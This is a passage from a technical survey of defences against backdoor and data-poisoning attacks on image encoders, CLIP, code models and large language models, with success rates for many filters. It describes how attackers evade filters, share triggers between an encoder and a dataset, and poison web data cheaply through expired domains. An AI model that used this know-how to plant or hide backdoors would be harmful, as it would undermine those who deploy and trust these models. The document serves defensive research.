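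### How a wrong seed spreads

A mistake in the initial set can lead to more as the pool grows. If one of the ten trusted "birds" is an aeroplane with the grey pixel, the model may learn to link the pixel to the label and assign a low loss to other aeroplanes with the pixel. Some of them enter the pool in the next round, which strengthens the link and lets in more.

With one, two or three poisoned seeds, none of the four attacks tested against adaptive splitting succeeded more than 4.1% of the time. With four poisoned seeds, the blended-image attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and a clean-label attack 98.9%, while a patch attack and a warp attack still failed. One would expect such an abrupt change if the backdoor either dies out or reinforces itself.

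Picking seeds at random would therefore be risky. In the blended-image attack, about a third of the images in the target class were poisoned, so ten random images from that class would include at least four poisoned ones roughly 44% of the time.

Using fewer seeds is no safer, even if they are all clean. With only one seed per class, the blended-image and warp attacks each succeeded more than 99% of the time, probably because the model was too inaccurate to tell which images to add next. Growing the pool too fast in the first stage also let in a lot of poison, especially under the warp and clean-label attacks.

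Adding a fixed share of every class is riskier than choosing from the whole dataset, because the poison is concentrated in one class. When that class runs out of good candidates, poisoned examples fill the rest of its quota. In Trusted Core Bootstrapping, cautious rates for both methods kept the success rate of the blended-image attack at 4.5%, while the fastest rates tested let it rise to 44%.

An attacker who knows the seed rules can try to make poisoned images resemble the seeds. *Secure Transfer Learning* designed a trigger that moves an image's features towards those of the target class's seeds in several layers at once. The trigger strength below is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

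| Strength of the trigger | Poisoned seeds | Attack success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 1 | 13.4% |
| 12 | 4 | 21.5% |
| 16 | 38 | 92.5% |

A stronger trigger is also easier to learn, so the seeds only partly explain the rise in the success rate. Still, the defence collapsed only when the trigger was strong enough for poisoned examples to make up more than half of the target class's seeds.

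### What happens to unusual clean images

Every method that starts from typical examples is slow to accept unusual ones. When Trusted Core Bootstrapping stops at 90% of CIFAR-10, it leaves out 5,000 images, at most 1,250 of them poisoned, so at least 3,750 clean images go unused. A model could probably learn the most about rare cases from these images. Leaving out clean images does more harm when the dataset is small. In one test on STL-10, accuracy fell from 76% to 65%.

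Adaptive splitting loses less, because the model can still learn from the excluded images without their labels. Its final stage also recovers many of the difficult clean images, and accuracy was only about 80% without it. But this stage is sensitive to how long the copied model trains. If the model trains for several passes instead of one, it also learns the difficult clean images, and the drop in loss no longer distinguishes them from the poison.

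SCR can make a different mistake when a group of clean images is missing from the reference set. If 5% of the birds are ostriches, a random sample of thirty birds will include no ostriches about 21% of the time. The blend then cannot reproduce what ostriches have in common, so their residuals share a direction, as those of poisoned images do. If the shift is strong enough, SCR will treat the bird class as suspect and flag the ostriches.

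Choosing the references with Meta-Sift or the two seed rules would make this more likely, because these methods tend to select typical images. The trusted birds would be less varied than the class as a whole, and their scores would be closer together, lowering the cut-off. A defender who takes SCR's references from the suspect data therefore has to balance purity against variety, because the birds that are safest to trust are also the least useful for explaining an ostrich.

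## When the pretrained model or its training data may be poisoned too

A defender who borrows an encoder has to rely on the encoder's supplier, though they rely less on the dataset's supplier. *Secure Transfer Learning* lists three ways an encoder could come with a backdoor. Its developer might have put one there. Someone else might have taken a clean encoder, trained a backdoor into it and uploaded it to a public site such as Hugging Face. Or an attacker might have poisoned the images an honest developer trained it on.

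An attacker who trains the encoder has more power than one who only supplies data. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker trains the encoder to give any image with the trigger nearly the same features as images of the target class. A classifier that uses this encoder inherits the backdoor even if its own training data are clean. In one test with clean traffic-sign data, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

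### Four combinations of encoder and dataset

If the poison is only in the dataset, the encoder is as useful as any other clean outside model. It can expose wrong labels, but it may miss clean-label poison.

If only the encoder has a backdoor, the dataset contains no poison for the filter to find. The encoder's trigger doesn't appear in any training image, so the backdoor doesn't distort the images' features. The encoder is still dangerous to deploy as part of the final model, and the filter's correct result of flagging nothing is not evidence that the encoder is safe.

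One attacker might also poison the encoder while an unrelated attacker poisons the dataset with a different trigger. The encoder's backdoor should then have little effect on how the encoder processes the dataset's poison, so the encoder can still help a filter. But removing all the poison from the dataset leaves the encoder's own backdoor in place. In one of *Secure Transfer Learning*'s tests on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the encoder's trigger worked 34.9% of the time and the dataset's trigger 82.7%.

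The most dangerous combination is an encoder and a dataset with the same trigger and target class, which could happen if both come from the same dishonest supplier. The encoder gives a triggered aeroplane the features of a bird, so the label "bird" appears to fit and a label check misses it. An outlier search may fail too. DRUPE, another attack on encoders, trains the encoder to make the features of triggered images blend in with those of clean ones.

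However, a shared trigger can help a filter that looks for quickly learned examples. That kind of filter failed on traffic signs when the encoder was clean. With a BadEncoder encoder that shared the dataset's trigger, the 1,960 signs whose loss fell fastest included 401 of the roughly 525 poisoned ones. With a DRUPE encoder, the number was 458. The backdoored encoder already gave the poisoned images features that fitted the attacker's label, so the classifier had little left to learn. Even a perfect filter would still leave the defender using a backdoored encoder.

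### Testing the defence with a backdoored CLIP

CLIP-guided defence flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability or if an early copy of the suspect model is unusually confident about it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* tests what happens when CLIP itself has a backdoor, but only with a simple patch trigger.

| CLIP's backdoor, compared with the dataset's | Accuracy | Success of the dataset's trigger | Success of CLIP's trigger |
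|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, different target class | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Same trigger, same target class | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Suppose the dataset contains pictures of cats with a patch, labelled "truck". If CLIP's backdoor has a different trigger, CLIP still recognises the cats and gives "truck" a low probability. If the backdoor has the same trigger but its target class is "ship", CLIP wrongly predicts "ship" and still gives "truck" a low probability, so the label check works in both cases.

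Two models with different backdoors can check each other, because each makes its attacker's chosen mistake only on images with its own trigger. A poisoned image goes undetected only if both models give it the attacker's label, and attackers who don't coordinate are unlikely to pick the same trigger and the same class.

When CLIP is poisoned with the same trigger and target class as the training data, it gives "truck" a high probability on the poisoned images, so its score no longer helps identify them. The defence still worked because the suspect model had learned the patch quickly, and that model's score was enough to identify the poison. CLIP's guidance during the repair would also have been wrong for these images, but the unlearning loss pushed the suspect model away from "truck".

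This result may not hold for other triggers. If CLIP were poisoned with the same trigger and target class, the defender would have little to rely on except the suspect model's score, and that score is much less reliable when the trigger changes from image to image.

The second model can be a segmentation model rather than a classifier. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares the objects a poisoned CLIP identifies in an image with those a segmentation model finds by dividing the image into regions and labeling them. Mismatches between the two lists point to a possible trigger. But the segmentation model receives CLIP's list as a prompt, so the two lists are not fully independent.

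Models can also share a backdoor without a coordinated attack. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M that came from 798 similar images captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They reconstructed one trigger from their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and another from a public model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M. When they added these triggers to ImageNet pictures, the models matched the pictures to the cake caption 92.4% and 98.9% of the time. Two attempts to construct a trigger for "great white shark" in the same way reached only 45.4% and 13.1%, so the method does not produce such strong triggers for every caption.

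### Filtering the encoder's channels

Trusted Core Bootstrapping, which grows a pool of clean images from a few seeds, also repairs the encoder. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each responds to a particular kind of pattern. The repair is meant to keep the channels that the clean task needs and replace the rest, which may include those that serve the backdoor.

An earlier method, which needed no clean images, removed the channels whose weights allowed their output to change the most. *Secure Transfer Learning* found no reliable link between those channels and the ones a trigger affected in a poisoned encoder. Removing the channels the method selected reduced accuracy along with the attack success rate.

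The newer method uses a clean subset grown from the seeds, normally a fifth of the dataset. It has three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Training raises the loss on the whole suspect dataset until accuracy falls to a chosen level. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the channels' outputs and contain less than 1% of the encoder's parameters.
2. **Recover.** Every channel gets a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Training adjusts only these multipliers to restore accuracy on the clean subset.
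3. **Replace.** The defender goes back to the original encoder, keeps the 90% of channels in each layer with the highest multipliers and resets the others to random values. The reset channels then train together with the classifier on the clean pool.

In the second step, the method chooses the multipliers m that minimise

the average of L(f(g(x; m ⊙ θ′)), y) over the clean subset

Here g is the encoder, θ′ its weights after unlearning, f the classifier and L the loss. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel's weights by that channel's multiplier. The clean subset contains no triggers, so keeping a channel that responds only to the trigger does not reduce this loss.

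*Secure Transfer Learning* first tested channel filtering on 17 combinations of a poisoned encoder and a clean dataset. After filtering, no attack succeeded more than 4.0% of the time. Accuracy often rose because the reset channels could adapt to the new task. In the traffic-sign test with BadEncoder, it went from 80.8% to 90.1%. But in a CIFAR-10 test with another attack, it fell from 75.3% to 62.4%.

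The complete defence also worked when the encoder and dataset shared a trigger. It cut the success rates of BadEncoder and DRUPE attacks from at least 99% to below 10% in every test. Two of the tests used a vision transformer and treated parts of its linear layers as channels. In those two tests, attack success fell from nearly 100% to 2.5% and 5.6%, and accuracy fell by 2.5 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively.

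When the attackers were unrelated, the defence reduced the two success rates in the ImageNet example from 34.9% to 1.3% and from 82.7% to 4.6%. In another combination, the dataset's trigger still worked 10.9% of the time.

All of this depends on the seeds being clean, and the seed rules use features from the suspect encoder.

Not knowing whether the encoder or the dataset is poisoned can also reduce accuracy. With a BadEncoder encoder and a clean STL-10 dataset, the classifier was 76.6% accurate before any defence. When the defender knew that the dataset was clean, channel filtering kept accuracy at 76.3%. When the defender didn't know, they had to run the complete method, which left out part of an already small dataset, and accuracy fell to 55.2%.

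On CIFAR-10, the complete method took about 18 minutes and used 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory. Channel filtering took less than two of those minutes.

### Checking images with a suspect encoder

A defender may also have to use an encoder they cannot repair. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check each image as it arrives, using only the suspect encoder. These researchers are not the team behind decoupled training.

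The method gradually hides more of an image and measures how its features change. In a poisoned image, the trigger dominates the features while it remains visible, so hiding other parts makes little difference. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the backdoor stops working and the features change abruptly. The features of a clean image change more smoothly.

BackdoorIDS divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid and hides the squares one by one in random order, computing features at each stage until three-quarters of the image is hidden. It then clusters the feature vectors. The average distance among the first five, multiplied by a constant, sets how close vectors must be to join the same cluster. For a triggered image this distance is very small, so a later jump in the features splits the sequence into several clusters. BackdoorIDS flags any image whose features form more than one cluster.

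In five tests with backdoored encoders, BackdoorIDS detected between 82.8% and 97.0% of triggered images. The lowest figure, for DRUPE, understates the method's performance because about half of the missed images did not activate the backdoor.

The method also flagged between 17.4% and 28.4% of clean images. In the BadEncoder test on house numbers, it flagged about 4,300 clean images and 1,250 triggered ones. If the system rejects every flagged image, its accuracy on clean images falls from 79.1% to 65.7%. For one CLIP encoder, a coarser 8 × 8 grid reduced the false positive rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also reduced the true positive rate from 95.8% to 86.4%.

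BackdoorIDS does not show whether an encoder has a backdoor. Its false positive rates are so high that it would probably flag many images even with a clean encoder, and it cannot find a trigger that does not appear in any of the images it checks. A defender could run it on a suspect training set to look for a trigger shared with the encoder, a case where a label check fails. But at the 0.2 seconds per image measured for CLIP, checking 2.3 million images would take more than five days on one graphics card.

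### Cleaning the data that trains CLIP

The developer of a general encoder may have no trusted earlier model to use. CLIP learns from images and captions gathered from the web, which have no fixed classes for a filter to examine one at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore train CLIP on the suspect data and use the trained model's features to look for poisoned examples.

The researchers used CC3M, which originally had about three million captioned images, though only 2.3 million were still available. In one attack, they added a small patch to 0.01% of the images, or about 230, and gave them captions about bananas. The resulting model classified every test picture with the patch as a banana. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web dataset for $10 by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to.

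The patch gives the poisoned images similar features, far from those of clean images. To find them, the filter draws random batches of 2,048 pairs and measures how isolated each image is. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch. One of the scores is

score(q) = the average of d(q)/d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

A score near 1 means q is about as isolated as its neighbours, while a much higher score suggests that q is poisoned. A refined version, DAO, also adjusts for the number of dimensions in which the points around each neighbour spread.

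When few images are poisoned, small batches usually keep them apart. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image shares its batch with another only about one time in five, so almost all its neighbours are clean and far away. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, which can be one another's nearest neighbours. At that rate, DAO worked badly with 16 neighbours but almost perfectly with 256.

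Each detection score below is the chance that a random poisoned image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The fast-learning filter flags images with a low loss early in training. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output. SafeCLIP, a method for training CLIP safely, includes its own filter. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded before and after the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP from scratch.

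| Attack | Poison rate | Fast-learning filter | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP's filter | DAO | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 27.9% | 97.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 97.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 46.4% | 99.6% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Warp | 0.1% | 56.1% | 99.2% | 85.8% | 99.9% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
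| Blended image | 0.1% | 60.1% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 53.2% | 95.3% | 78.1% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

Even the plain distance d(q) scored at least 96.7% in these tests. Cognitive Distillation came close except when the captions were correct, but it took 11.2 hours on four graphics cards, compared with about 15 minutes for the density methods. Neither time includes training CLIP, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. The defender has to train it twice, so the search is a small part of the total computing time.

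Removing 10% of the dataset deletes about 230,000 pairs to catch 230 poisoned ones in the patch attack. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%, probably because many of the deleted pairs were useless, such as those whose images were placeholders for originals that were no longer available. But the model in these tests was much weaker than the pretrained models people usually use, such as the CLIP in CLIP-guided defence, which is 63.3% accurate on ImageNet.

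Filtering also compared well with methods that try to train CLIP safely on the poisoned data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) explains that one such method, RoCLIP, matches each image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own, which breaks the link between a triggered image and the attacker's caption. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the blended-image attack succeeded 51.4% of the time with RoCLIP, 53.6% with SafeCLIP, and 0.6% with ordinary training on the filtered data.

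The choice of inspecting model still matters. When the image encoder was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, DAO's score fell from 99.9% to 84.5% for the blended image and from 97.1% to 70.8% for the patch with correct captions. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on it.

They also tested an attacker who trained the model to make poisoned images look less isolated, and detection still worked. But that attacker controlled the training, so the test does not show what an attacker could achieve by designing only the poisoned pairs. They tested only triggers in images, whereas *ToxicTextCLIP* demonstrates attacks that poison the captions.

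### Pretraining text and other data

Large language models have the same problem, with even larger datasets. Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, so *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) recommends choosing trusted sources as well as screening for poison. Poison is hard to filter out when it makes up a tiny share of the text. Ordinary quality filters may remove some of it, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much injected web content gets through them. For data that combine several types of input, *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter based on agreement between rankings from different features.

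A filter's scores can also separate poisoned examples well from clean ones while the filter flags the wrong group. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in data used to improve a language model's benchmark scores. One filter used GPT-2, an older public model, to flag text that was unusually hard for it to predict. But the poisoned text was easier for GPT-2 to predict than the clean text in all three datasets, and the filter caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned text when allowed to flag up to 5% of the clean examples.

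A second filter used the poisoned model and flagged the examples with the highest loss. When a poisoned example was paired with a clean one, the filter ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious at most 2.9% of the time, because the model had learned the poison especially well. Flagging the lowest losses instead would have raised this to at least 97.1%, but the defender would have had to know in advance whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples.

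## Repeated cycles of training, filtering and retraining

An obvious remedy for a filter that misses some poison is to run it again. The defender computes new features with the retrained model, deletes more examples and trains a third model. The model that ends one round can inspect the data in the next, so k rounds need k + 1 trainings:

total time = (k + 1) × training time + k × scoring time

Zeng and colleagues measured these times for CIFAR-10 on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Training a network took 5,411 seconds, about an hour and a half. They timed the scoring methods as ways to pick clean images, but a filter could use the same scores. The last two columns are calculated from their measurements using the formula, except in the first row, where each round needs only 210 seconds of partial training and the defender trains one full model at the end.

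| Scoring method | Time to obtain scores | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss early in training | 210 s | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Spectral signatures | 5,411 s + 15 s | 3.0 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Distance to a reconstructed typical image | 5,411 s + 300 s | 3.1 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Each image's influence on its own loss | 5,411 s + 19,832 s | 8.5 hours | 29.6 hours |

Training takes nearly all the time in the spectral signatures method, so a faster scoring rule would save almost nothing. The early-loss method is fast because it stops after five passes through the data. The influence method is the only one in which scoring takes longer than training, and Zeng and colleagues dropped it from their ImageNet tests because it took too long.

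### When a second round has something to find

Tran and colleagues' filter missed 57 poisoned aeroplane images in the grey-pixel attack. These were too few to reinstall the backdoor, and retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%.

Those 57 images would also be hard to find in a second round, which Tran and colleagues did not try. The retrained network has barely learned the trigger, so its features are unlikely to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The filter also removed 375 images from the bird class, leaving 4,875, and the share that are poisoned aeroplanes fell from 4.8% to 1.2%. To meet the distance condition that Tran and colleagues proved sufficient, the remaining poisoned images would have to lie about twice as far from the birds as before.

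A second round has a stronger signal when the first has failed and the retrained model still has a working backdoor. But the same filter has already missed the poison once in a model that had learned the trigger, and may well miss it again for the same reason. Suppose the filter deletes 375 clean birds in every round and none of the poisoned aeroplanes. After four rounds, the poisoned share of the class has risen from 4.8% to 6.7%, which makes the poison slightly easier to find, but 1,500 of the 5,000 clean birds are gone.

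A defender who only wants to catch poisoned images that the first pass missed can keep the first model's features, delete the flagged images and recompute the direction of greatest variation. This takes about 15 seconds and uses a network that has learned the trigger. It would help most when a few extreme images had dominated the first calculation.

Repetition also uses up clean data. Spectral signatures deletes about 7.5% of the dataset per round in this example, whether or not any poison remains. If each round deletes 7.5% of what is left, the share remaining after four rounds is

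0.925⁴ ≈ 0.73

The defender has then deleted about 13,500 images to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. Each round removes the images that are most unusual according to the current model, so the deletions are not random. A filter that can flag no images, as SCR did on unpoisoned datasets, is safer to repeat.

Confusion training and HARVEY also use repeated rounds of training, but they do so to make the inspecting model respond more strongly to the poison. The defender permanently deletes data only at the end.

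### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

Iterative trimmed loss minimisation, the subject of *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018), builds repetition into training. The defender chooses the share α of the dataset to keep and usually begins with a model trained on everything. Each round has two steps:

1. Compute every example's loss under the current model, and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
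2. Train on those examples, then return to the full dataset for the next selection.

An example left out in one round can be included again in a later one. The method searches for the model and subset that together give the lowest total loss. Choosing the best-fitting examples lowers the total for the current model, and training lowers it for the current subset. If training always finds the best model for that subset, the total never rises.

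Repeatedly removing high-loss examples and retraining suits random labelling mistakes, which are hard to fit while the model is still learning the general pattern. But a backdoor can be easy to fit. Once the model has learned that a grey pixel means "bird", the poisoned aeroplane pictures have a low loss, so the method keeps them and deletes blurred or unusual clean pictures instead. Further rounds train the model on the poisoned pictures again, which reinforces the mistake.

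In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard compare this method with their own on dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. They count an attack as successful on a test image only if the network classifies the image correctly without the trigger and gives it the attacker's label with the trigger. The table shows some of their results.

| Source and target class | Poisoned images | No filter | Trimmed loss | Incompatibility clustering |
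|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to bird | 250 | 75.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse to deer | 250 | 76.2% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Horse to deer | 500 | 87.8% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Horse to deer | 1,000 | 92.9% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| Ship to frog | 500 | 87.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| Ship to frog | 1,000 | 93.2% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| Bird to dog | 250 | 81.7% | 81.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird to dog | 1,000 | 81.2% | 77.9% | 74.4% |

The trimmed-loss method could have removed every poisoned image, since it left out four times as many images as the attacker had poisoned. In the truck attack, it removed almost all the poison. But with 1,000 poisoned images, it hardly weakened any of the attacks shown, probably because the network had learned those triggers thoroughly.

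### Finding groups that only help themselves

Incompatibility clustering also looks for examples with a low loss, but it does not assume that they are clean. It assumes that training on clean data does not help a model learn poisoned data, and vice versa.

Let e(A | B) be the average error on group A after training on a random part of A and B combined, and let e(A) be the error after training on a random part of A alone. B is incompatible with A if adding it does not help:

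e(A) ≤ e(A | B)

Suppose that a group G mixes clean examples C with poisoned examples P, and that each is incompatible with the other. The total error on G is the sum of the errors on its two parts, so

|G| e(G) = |C| e(C | P) + |P| e(P | C) ≥ |C| e(C) + |P| e(P)

where |G| is the number of examples in G. The weighted average of e(C) and e(P) is therefore no higher than e(G), which means that at least one of the two pure groups does as well as the mixture. This is why the smallest group with the lowest possible error must be all clean or all poisoned.

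Nobody can check every group, so the practical method approximates the search. It trains a model briefly on a random quarter of the current group, measures the loss on all the remaining data and keeps the examples with the lowest losses. Over a few repetitions, the group shrinks to about 12% of CIFAR-10. The method then sets this group aside and repeats the process on the rest until it has divided the dataset into eight groups.

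Three such runs produce 24 groups. A separate model trained on each group then predicts a label for every image. The filter keeps an image if the most common prediction matches its given label, and it also keeps the half of each class with the lowest loss. Unlike trimmed loss minimisation, this method uses a vote, so if one group is all poison, the models trained on clean groups should outvote that group's model.

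Jin and colleagues tested the method on 165 combinations of dataset, attack and poison rate, and it cut attack success below 1% in 134. It succeeded in 50 of 55 cases when the attacker poisoned 5% of the source class, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. On CIFAR-10 it did worst against larger triggers, such as a peace sign blended into the corner, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 cases. It succeeded in 20 of 24 cases against attackers who chose which images to poison by studying how the method behaved on clean data.

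The filter can fail abruptly when the number of poisoned images increases. In one attack, it left 47 of 500 poisoned images in place, but when the same attack used 1,000, it left 981 (last row of the table). The filter usually also deleted between 3,600 and 4,000 clean images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to 91%.

The groups are small, but there are many models to train. The 24 voting models each make 40 passes through about 12% of the data, which is equivalent to about 115 passes through the whole dataset. A cleaning step then makes 100 passes through the images that remain after the vote, and the final model makes another 100. Not counting the search for groups, this is about three times as much training as usual.

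### Checking a suspected cluster by retraining

Activation clustering always divides a class into two clusters, even if the class contains no poison. The defender therefore needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose training a new model without the suspected cluster and using it to classify the examples left out. They calculate

score = (examples classified as their given label) / (examples classified as the most common other class)

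and treat a cluster as poisoned if the score is below 1. If the cluster contains the 250 aeroplanes labelled "bird", a model that has never trained on them should mostly answer "aeroplane". If it contains ordinary birds, the model should answer "bird".

In Chen and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, while clusters from clean classes scored at least 3.5. The check also reveals which class the poisoned examples came from. In the poisoned digit clusters, the new model assigned at least 90% of the examples to their source class.

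The same comparison fails in cross-validation because random folds leave poison in every training set. It works here only if the cluster contains most of the poison. If the clustering catches 100 of the 250 poisoned aeroplanes and the other 150 still install the backdoor, the new model will classify the 100 as birds and they will pass the check. A correctly labelled bird with a trigger would also pass, because the new model should classify it as a bird.

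How much extra computation the check adds depends on its result. If the cluster is poisoned, the defender can deploy the model already trained without it. Otherwise, the training only provides reassurance that the cluster is clean.

Chen and colleagues also tried two checks that need no retraining. One compares the sizes of the clusters. With 15% poison, the split was usually about 85 to 15, while the most uneven split in a clean class was 70 to 30. The other uses a silhouette score, which is higher when the two clusters are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, but two poisoned ones scored only 0.10 and 0.09. They found the retraining check the most reliable.

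They also avoided retraining from scratch by correcting the labels of the poisoned digits they had identified and continuing to train the backdoored model on those examples alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training a new model took 80 passes through the full dataset. For every digit, the error rate on clean and poisoned examples together fell from between 31% and 36% to at most 1.6%. Relabelling works only if the defender knows the source class, and it can't correct poisoned examples whose labels are already right.

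### Several attacks at once

Repeated filtering might be most useful when a dataset contains several triggers, since one round could remove the most obvious trigger and the next could find another. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and a traffic sign dataset with six. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried more than one trigger. The networks learned all the attacks fairly well and lost little accuracy on clean images.

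None of the six existing defences tested was adequate, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. Among the defences that left a usable model on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures did best, but three attacks still succeeded almost every time. Those tests used one round of filtering. A second round would start with a network that still had those three backdoors, and the filter had already missed them in a network that had learned them.

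One attack can also make another more effective. A single-pixel trigger on traffic signs succeeded 1% of the time when used alone, but more than 90% of the time when combined with other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack, which put a small patch in the same corner as the pixel, made the network more sensitive to that part of the image. If so, removing the patched images might disable the single-pixel attack even if the filter missed its poison.

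The BaDLoss filter needs one round and 250 clean images. It records each image's loss after each of 30 passes through the data, then scores the image by the average distance between its sequence of losses and the 50 nearest sequences from the clean images. It can flag images that the network learns unusually fast or unusually slowly, whereas many filters look only for fast learning.

| Dataset | Average success with BaDLoss | Average success with the other defences |
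|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | 8.0% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs, six attacks | 10.3% | 84.3% |

BaDLoss always deletes 40% of the dataset. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so it discarded at least a third of the clean ones. When the researchers tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 one at a time, average accuracy after filtering was 85.1%, compared with 91.9% without a defence. Running the filter twice would leave 36% of the data. An attacker might also avoid detection by choosing a poison rate at which networks learn poisoned and clean images at about the same speed. Networks learned images blended with random noise more slowly than clean ones when the poison rate was low and faster when it was high, so the speeds would match somewhere in between.

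### Filtering during a single training run

Some methods avoid a second training run. Anti-Backdoor Learning, as Alex and colleagues describe it, trains for a few passes over the data, sets aside the examples with the lowest loss and continues training on the rest. It then raises the loss on the examples it set aside, to weaken any part of the backdoor the model learned at the start. This takes little more computation than one ordinary training run. Adaptive splitting also filters during training, by moving images in and out of its clean pool.

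The model has to identify the poison while it is still learning, which is difficult. In Alex and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time, the attacks' average success rate was 81.3% with Anti-Backdoor Learning and 79.2% with no defence. The defence did better on traffic signs, where it cut the success rate of a patch attack from 90.4% to 2.0%, but two attacks that blended a pattern into the image still succeeded almost every time.

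### Judging a filter without retraining

Much of the computing time in repeated cycles goes to trying different settings. A defender comparing ten cut-offs by final attack success rate has to train ten more models. In their work on code, Le and colleagues tested 252 combinations of attack and filter setting, which took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics cards, or five hours each.

Le and colleagues looked for a measure that is easier to compute and would predict attack success after retraining. Researchers often use the true positive rate, but Le and colleagues recommend the share of the kept data that is clean. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the settings matched their ranking by attack success after retraining, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

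| Tests included | True positive rate | Clean share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 1% poison | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5% poison | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| 10% poison | 0.01 | 0.57 |

Some of the advantage in the first row comes from mixing poison rates. Catching 90% of the poison leaves ten times as many poisoned examples at a rate of 10% as at 1%, and only the second measure reflects this. The gaps at 5% and 10% are harder to explain, because at a fixed poison rate and number of deletions, both measures depend only on how much poison remains and so must rank the settings identically. The tests used two deletion levels, but these were close together and should not have changed the order much.

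Neither measure can fully replace retraining. With 5% of the data poisoned and a fixed piece of code as the trigger, the best setting left data that were 99.83% clean, yet the attack still worked 28% of the time. When the trigger was adapted to each function, the remaining data were slightly less clean, at 99.67%, but the attack never worked.

A defender cannot calculate either number, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers can use the numbers to compare filters on known attacks. A defender could plant harmless poison and measure how much of it the filter catches, but the result would apply only to attacks similar to the planted one.

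Le and colleagues also suggest a rough test for heavy poisoning that needs no retraining. A model trained on poisoned data scores unusually high on test data with the same poison, because it reproduces the attacker's fixed summary exactly. In their tests, the score for summary quality rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a 10% poison rate but barely moved at 1%. A defender could use this test to choose between filter settings for high and low poison rates.

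### Inspecting with a small model

A small inspecting model makes each round cheaper. If training it costs a fraction s as much as training the final model, then k rounds cost about

1 + k × s

final trainings, plus scoring, instead of k + 1. With s at 0.05, four rounds cost 1.2 times as much as training without a filter.

The results with ResNet18 on ImageNet support this approach for images, since a much larger vision transformer trained on the cleaned data had no working backdoor. But the small model has to be able to learn the trigger, and ResNet20, which is much smaller than ResNet18, did badly at separating one attack's poison from the clean data.

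The choice of model mattered for code too. In Le and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures stopped the fixed trigger with CodeBERT at a 1% poison rate, but with CodeT5 the trigger worked every time at every setting. It also worked every time with Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, even though more than 99.9% of the functions left after filtering were clean. A more capable model may need fewer examples to learn a backdoor, so an amount of leftover poison that is harmless in the small inspecting model could be dangerous in the final one.

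### Language models and a near-constant number of documents

The number of poisoned documents needed to attack a large language model seems to depend surprisingly little on the model's size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Half of the models, including the largest ones, received about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters.

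The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

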